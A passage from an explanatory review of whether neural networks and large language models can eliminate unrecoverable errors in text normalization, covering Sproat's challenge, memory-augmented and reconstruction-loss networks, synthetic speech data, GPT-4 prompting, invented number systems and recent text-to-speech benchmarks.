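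Long documents add another source of error. Liao and Melero split these documents into parts and gave the model only the glossary entries whose terms occurred in each part. If the program failed to recognize a term because of its ending, the model did not receive the entry.

Models can also receive the right term and still not use it. In another of Gebeşce and colleagues' tests, models received a Turkish sentence, the term to correct and usually an expert's hint, and had to write the corrected term in the form the sentence needed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave the exact expected answer 40% of the time, compared with 60% for people. In most of the models' errors, they kept a familiar term despite the hint. The low human score suggests some other answers were also acceptable. Both models are now several generations old.

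Hints worked better in *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), which describes a translation system for an Amazonian language with few written sources. Adding hints changed the translations of 34 terms. It made 26 correct, including 24 in a form that fitted the sentence, and only one change was a real loss. On unfamiliar legal text, the system generally preserved sentence structure, article numbers and many other numerical expressions, but it often got terms such as "civil registry" and "death certificate" wrong. The written sources translate several of these terms differently, so a glossary's author would first have to choose between translations.

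A model that follows a glossary will also follow its mistakes. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) tested translation with faulty reference material in the prompt. This material significantly affected even Claude Sonnet 4's translations of idioms, and tests on terminology showed a similar pattern.

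## Whether better training and larger models remove the errors

Grammars, lexicons and taggers are added to the network from outside to prevent errors, and people have to build and maintain them. In 2022, Sproat challenged researchers to eliminate unrecoverable errors in text normalization with neural methods alone. Some had already tried after the 2016 challenge by changing the network or its training. More recent attempts mostly give the task to a language model.

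### The reasons for the challenge

Sproat was responding to a 2021 article by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Their plan for the future of AI did not include symbolic methods such as hand-written rules, and in an accompanying video Bengio criticized hybrids of neural and symbolic methods. Sproat and his colleagues had proposed one, a network with a finite-state grammar, so he offered text normalization as a test case.

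He mainly argued that more training data would not be enough. A network trained on thousands of numbers and their readings can still misread one, often by a power of ten, as when it reads 100,000 as "ten thousand", because it has learned only an approximation of the rule.

Sproat also pointed out that children learn to read numbers by memorizing the basic number words, practicing counting and having lessons on how digits correspond to words, rather than from huge lists of examples. Even then, 69% of French sixth-graders in a study he cited could not write a number like "seventeen million two thousand and fifty-eight" in digits. Similarly, someone who knows that "ha" means hectares probably learned it from a dictionary or another reference book. A model might therefore need knowledge that paired examples don't contain, and a grammar is a crude way to supply it.

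A system no longer qualifies as using "neural methods alone" if a developer adds a rule to correct even one misreading. Sproat gives the example of a transformer that solved integrals. It proposed up to 50 solutions, and its developers counted the answer as correct if conventional mathematical software found a correct one among them. He compares that software to a finite-state filter.

### A network with a separate memory

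In 2018, Pramanik and Hussain replaced the usual recurrent network with a differentiable neural computer, which can write to and read from a separate table of numbers as it processes the input. They hoped it would learn step-by-step procedures for reading numbers and measures. A separate classifier first decided which tokens needed normalizing.

On the 2016 test data, the network made a few harmless date errors, such as reading the year 1968 as "one thousand nine hundred sixty eight", but none that changed the date. It still got some units and currencies wrong, and it read 14356007 as "one million four hundred thirty five thousand six hundred seven". The improvement on dates could be due to chance, because Sproat and Jaitly's attention network had made at most four errors on about 2,800 English dates.

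To check that the network used its memory, Pramanik and Hussain replaced everything it read from memory with zeros. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 18.7% on dates and from 98.6% to 2.1% on measures, so the trained network clearly depended on its memory. But a network trained without memory would have learned to work without it, so the test doesn't show that memory prevents errors.

Pramanik and Hussain's counts of training examples suggest a simpler explanation, that the network had seen too few examples of some items. Dates in the form 11/10/2008 occurred 17,712 times, while "mA" and "g/cm3" each occurred fewer than ten times. Of 273,111 counting numbers, only 1,941 were above a million, and all the unacceptable errors on counting numbers were in that range. They therefore repeated the rare examples until every unit occurred at least 100 times and numbers above a million occurred 10,000 times,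 then trained the network again.

| Class | Unacceptable errors before | Unacceptable errors after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | 4 | 0 | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| Counting numbers | 3 | 2 | 99.4% | 99.1% |

The network now read "295 ch" as 295 chains, an old unit of length, instead of 295 hours. Repetition suits units because the training data had only 253 of them, so a network can memorize each one, which it can't do for every large number. The zero for measures is also optimistic, because Pramanik and Hussain chose what to repeat after seeing the errors and then reused the same test, which had only 142 measures.

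Zhang and colleagues doubted that any change of architecture would eliminate the errors. Their whole-sentence transformer got 96.53% of English sentences right, compared with 97.75% for the best of their systems that also had to divide the text into tokens. The transformer's errors included reading "Yahoo!" as "o m l".

### Making the network rebuild its input

"Three kilometers" doesn't contain the information needed to recover "3 cm". Zhang and colleagues tried to make use of this during training. They added a second decoder, which had to reproduce the written input from the first decoder's internal vectors, $s_1, \dots, s_m$. The network then learned to reduce two losses at once, with a weight $\lambda$ on the second:

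$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(x \mid s_1, \dots, s_m)$$

The first term rewards the correct reading, and the second rewards keeping enough information to rebuild the input. Zhang and colleagues left out the second term for ordinary words and punctuation, where the output is a single marker and the decoder has only one vector to work from.

Adding the second loss had no measurable effect on the large Kaggle test. English accuracy was 99.17% without it and 99.15% with it, and Russian accuracy was 99.01% either way. On English tokens that needed real normalization, accuracy was 90.08% without it and 90.10% with it.

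One possible reason is that the second decoder uses the first decoder's vectors, not its output words. Those vectors could hold enough information about "cm" to rebuild the input and still lead the first decoder to output "kilometers". Zhang and colleagues didn't count unrecoverable errors in this experiment, so a small reduction may have gone unnoticed. Even their covering grammar, which corrected many such errors, raised overall accuracy on this test by only 0.05 percentage points.

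### Synthetic speech for recognizers

Developers can also create the examples that natural data lacks. Peyser, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Improving Performance of End-to-End ASR on Numeric Sequences* (2019) for a speech recognizer that wrote numbers directly as digits. They took sentence patterns from requests to Google's voice assistant, such as "how far away is" followed by a postal code, filled them with generated numbers and had a speech synthesizer read them aloud. Each training batch contained 10% synthetic examples and 90% real recordings.

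They also tried training the recognizer to write numbers as words, with a small second network to convert the words to digits. The table gives word error rates.

| Test | Original recognizer | With synthetic speech | With synthetic speech and conversion from words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real requests with numbers | 6.9% | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| Synthetic, short numbers | 7.6% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Synthetic, long numbers | 26.0% | 16.9% | 4.4% |
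| Synthetic, long numbers read in difficult ways | 92.7% | 74.8% | 11.3% |

One difficult reading is "double two double one oh" for 22110. The large improvements were all on synthetic tests that used the same sentence patterns as the added training data, but with different numbers and voices. On real speech, the synthetic examples helped only slightly, and the version with conversion did slightly worse than the original.

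The recognizer trained with synthetic speech still made substitution errors. It turned "house for rent 60003", where the number is a postal code, into "house for rent $6003". It wrote two postal codes, "48007 to 08618", as the telephone number 480-708-6618.

### Prompting GPT-4

A large language model has probably learned from reference works what "ha" means, so it may have the extra knowledge that Sproat thought necessary. Zhang, Bartley and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a prompt with 28 sentences and their correct readings, chosen so that each common type of expression appeared at least twice.

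The models produced 20 answers for each sentence, and a program took the most common one. In a trial on 1,000 sentences, this vote raised GPT-3.5's agreement with Kestrel from 91.1% to 92.1%. Voting amplifies whichever reading the model already gives most often. If each answer is right with probability 0.8, the right reading gets a majority of 20 votes 99.7% of the time. If the probability is 0.4 and the other answers all give the same wrong reading, the right one gets a majority only 13% of the time.

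Zhang, Bartley and colleagues then ran both models on 7,551 sentences. They sorted the real errors into six types, because a language model can go wrong in ways that a hand-written system rarely does:

| Type | Example | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong format for the context | a date of birth read digit by digit | 173 | 64 | 143 |
| Foreign text | "XIV" read as "quatorze" in a French sentence | 29 | 12 | 26 |
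| Paraphrase | "mooted" read as "suggested" | 26 | 12 | 1 |
| Added text | "Sure, I can do that" | 19 | 10 | 3 |
| Correction of the source | "he sleep" read as "he slept" | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Other | | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 264 | 108 | 174 |

The published figures for Kestrel add up to 173. Errors in the first row keep the original information, so they are all recoverable. GPT-4's nine unrecoverable errors and Kestrel's one are all of other types.

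Zhang, Bartley and colleagues take the results as an answer to Sproat. A general-purpose model with 28 examples made 38% fewer errors than a system with thousands of lines of rules. Only about one sentence in 840 had an unrecoverable error, and a listener could still find a clue to the original in some of those sentences.

But the challenge was about unrecoverable errors, and GPT-4 made nine times as many of them as Kestrel. If the two systems were equally prone to such errors, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Zhang, Bartley and colleagues themselves suggest adding a filter that limits the output for each type of expression, which would make the system a hybrid again. The study therefore makes a good case for using language models where an occasional false number is tolerable, but it doesn't meet Sproat's challenge.

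The counts also leave out any errors that both systems made in the same way. The researchers inspected only the 540 sentences where GPT-4's output still differed from Kestrel's after automatic screening, and counted both systems as correct on the other 7,011. Shared errors would add equally to both totals, so GPT-4 would still have eight more unrecoverable errors than Kestrel, but the ratio would change. Ten shared errors, for example, would raise the totals from 9 and 1 to 19 and 11. The prompt may have made shared errors more likely, because its example readings came from Kestrel.

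### Six invented number systems

Li and Sproat returned to the challenge in October 2026, but only for the naming of whole numbers. A model may already know the number names of any real language from its training data, so they invented six languages. These share a basic vocabulary but combine the words differently. In the simplest, every number is built from words for 1 to 9, 10, 100 and 1,000. The number 2022 shows some of the differences among the others:

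| Language | Name of 2022 | Order of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ferulian | *kei kero keifti sei* | two, thousand, twenty, two |
| Continental Ferulian | *kei kero sei pa keifti* | two, thousand, two and twenty |
| Lurefian | *kero kei keifti sei* | thousand, two, twenty, two |

Continental Ferulian resembles German, and Lurefian resembles Igbo, a West African language. In two of the languages, some words also change form depending on the word before them.

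The models received a few dozen examples in each language, including every number from 1 to 30, the remaining tens and a few larger numbers. They then had to name 500 new numbers between 1 and 999,999 without using the web. In one version of the test, the model had to work out the system and write the names itself. In the other, it wrote and ran a program. Only the first version tests Sproat's challenge, because in the second an ordinary program produces the output.

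Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, wrote programs that got almost no numbers completely right, and when it wrote the names itself, it did very badly in three of the six languages. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no errors in four languages. In the other two, its apparent errors came from the faulty rule in Li and Sproat's own grammar, which affected about 11% of numbers in this range. They had also accidentally left out three examples in those languages that might have revealed the rule. They conclude that Opus 4.8 performed the task perfectly and that number naming is practically solved.

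### How much 500 correct answers prove

If a model misreads a share $p$ of all numbers, its chance of getting 500 random ones right is $(1-p)^{500}$. The highest error rate that would still give it a 5% chance is

$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.006$$

With 95% confidence, the true error rate in each of the four languages without errors is below about 0.6%, or one number in 167. Pooling them gives 2,000 correct answers and a limit of 0.15%, but this limit is too low because each language had the same 500 numbers. Pramanik and Hussain found no errors on 142 measures, which gives a limit of 2.1% by the same formula.

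The test can't show that Opus 4.8 is more accurate than Gorman and Sproat's recurrent network from 2016. That network had an error rate of just under one in 10,000 on Russian number names, so it would get a perfect score on 500 numbers at least 95% of the time. Confirming an error rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 numbers without a mistake. The advance is that Opus 4.8 needed only a few dozen examples instead of 22 million.

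Random sampling also leaves out many awkward cases. About 90% of the numbers from 1 to 999,999 have six digits, and few contain the long runs of zeros that caused trouble in earlier translation tests. The test had no units, dates or currencies, and no sentences to show whether "123" is a quantity or part of an address. The model also didn't have to choose grammatical endings to suit a sentence, as it would in Russian. No published test appears to cover all of this for the leading models of late 2026 and count unrecoverable errors separately.

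There is even less evidence for languages with little text online. Li and Sproat mention that Sproat kept trying large models, including Google's Gemini, after 2022. English number names seemed mostly solved, but problems remained in lower-resource languages, even with extra training or many examples in the prompt. They give no error rates. In *PolyNorm*, Wong, Alshehri and colleagues (2025) prompted language models with a few examples and report lower word error rates than a production system in eight languages, but those rates don't show whether unrecoverable errors became rarer.

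### Speech models that read text directly

*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, a report from July 2026, tests how well six models that turn text directly into sound read written expressions, using 1,375 Chinese and English cases. The model it introduces had the best overall scores, 68.7% in Chinese and 65.7% in English. The next best scores were 59.3% and 60.5%, from two different models. These are the leading model's results by category:

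| Category | Example | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and times | 2023-12-01 | 84.2% | 78.2% |
| Money and finance | €99.99 | 43.7% | 82.8% |
| Abbreviations | CRISPR | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| Codes and addresses | V3.2.1 | 89.7% | 61.5% |
| Formulas, units and symbols | ΔG = ΔH − TΔS | 43.8% | 45.1% |

For scoring, a speech recognizer first transcribed the audio. The language model Gemini-2.5-Pro then received the original text, the transcript and a list of acceptable readings written by people, and marked the expression right or wrong. It was told to ignore the recognizer's mistakes, but if the transcript has "kilometers" where the text has "cm", the model can't determine whether the synthesizer said the wrong word or the recognizer transcribed the right word incorrectly. A recognizer may also hide a synthesizer's error by writing a more likely word than the one spoken.

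The test gives the same penalty for changing a price as for spelling out an abbreviation that people normally say as a word, so the scores can't be compared with GPT-4's nine unrecoverable errors. The test cases are also much harder than ordinary sentences. The scores are still further evidence that fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. The model misread about a third of these expressions, but in the same month it ranked first on a public leaderboard where listeners choose between pairs of voices.

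*CN-NewsTTS Bench* (Luo, 2026) separates wrong readings from unclear ones. Luo had seven commercial text-to-speech products read 800 artificial news items in Chinese, with 992 expressions to check. Three speech recognizers transcribed the audio, and a reading counted as right or wrong only if at least two agreed.

| Product | Right | Wrong | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 87.9% | 3.4% | 8.7% |
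| Azure | 75.6% | 0% | 24.4% |
| Google | 60.4% | 25.7% | 13.9% |
| MiniMax | 54.8% | 30.1% | 15.0% |
| Aliyun | 47.2% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| MiMo | 27.5% | 35.3% | 37.2% |
| AWS | 24.4% | 32.6% | 43.0% |

Luo ranks the products by their share of correct readings, so unclear cases count against them. Azure's lower rank comes entirely from unclear cases. Units were unclear 47% of the time, often because the transcripts didn't show how the product had read the symbol.

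Sports scores had the most wrong readings. Chinese uses one word between the numbers in a score and another in a range, and four of the products never read a score correctly. They usually read 96-91 as a range, "from 96 to 91". The output is fluent and the numbers are right, but the relation between them is wrong. A listener who knows the topic is sport could probably work out the meaning. The products may use hand-written rules, so these errors may not all come from neural networks.

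### Small models, speed and cost

A speech synthesizer has to normalize text in a fraction of a second, which rules out many large models. In *StreamTN*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to normalize a chatbot's Chinese replies as the chatbot writes them. They scored the output from 0 to 1 by how many of its characters matched a correct reading. Before this training, the model scored 0.487 with only a prompt, while a widely used set of hand-written rules scored 0.785.

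The trained model's score depended on how much text it received before it began generating output, because the first part of a text can be ambiguous. In English, for example, a model that has received only "123" can't determine whether "King Ave" or "pages" comes next.

| Tokens received before writing | Score | Delay before first output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.703 | 75 ms |
| 2 | 0.795 | 121 ms |
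| 4 | 0.894 | 213 ms |
| 8 | 0.907 | 394 ms |
| 16 | 0.924 | 756 ms |
| The whole text | 0.964 | not reported |

Most of the delay comes from waiting for the chatbot, which wrote about 20 tokens per second. Li and colleagues compromised on a wait of four tokens. At that setting, a much older type of recurrent network also scored 0.894, so pretraining on large amounts of text gave the small model no clear advantage in accuracy.

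The comparison with hand-written rules favors the trained models, because they learned from examples that followed the same guidelines as the test. The score is also a poor measure of unrecoverable errors. A 20-character reading with one wrong digit scores 0.95, even though it gives the wrong number.

*Ready to Speak* (2026) tested the prompting method of Wong and colleagues, using a separate 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to normalize each reply. It found that this doubled the total time, because the system had to write the reply and then rewrite it. The paper proposes training the chatbot to write "three centimeters" in the first place, which avoids the second step but can't help with a document that someone else has written. For comparison, Yath's Khmer grammars normalize a typical sentence in about 3 milliseconds on a laptop.

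Sproat also asked whether it costs less to hire a linguist to write a grammar or to label enough data to train a network. In 2022, he knew of no serious comparison across languages. A third option now is to use a large model once to prepare the training data for a small one. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-70B write the readings for their 95,793 training examples. They checked 5% of these by hand and found that 98.2% followed their guidelines. At that rate, about 1,700 of the training examples were faulty.
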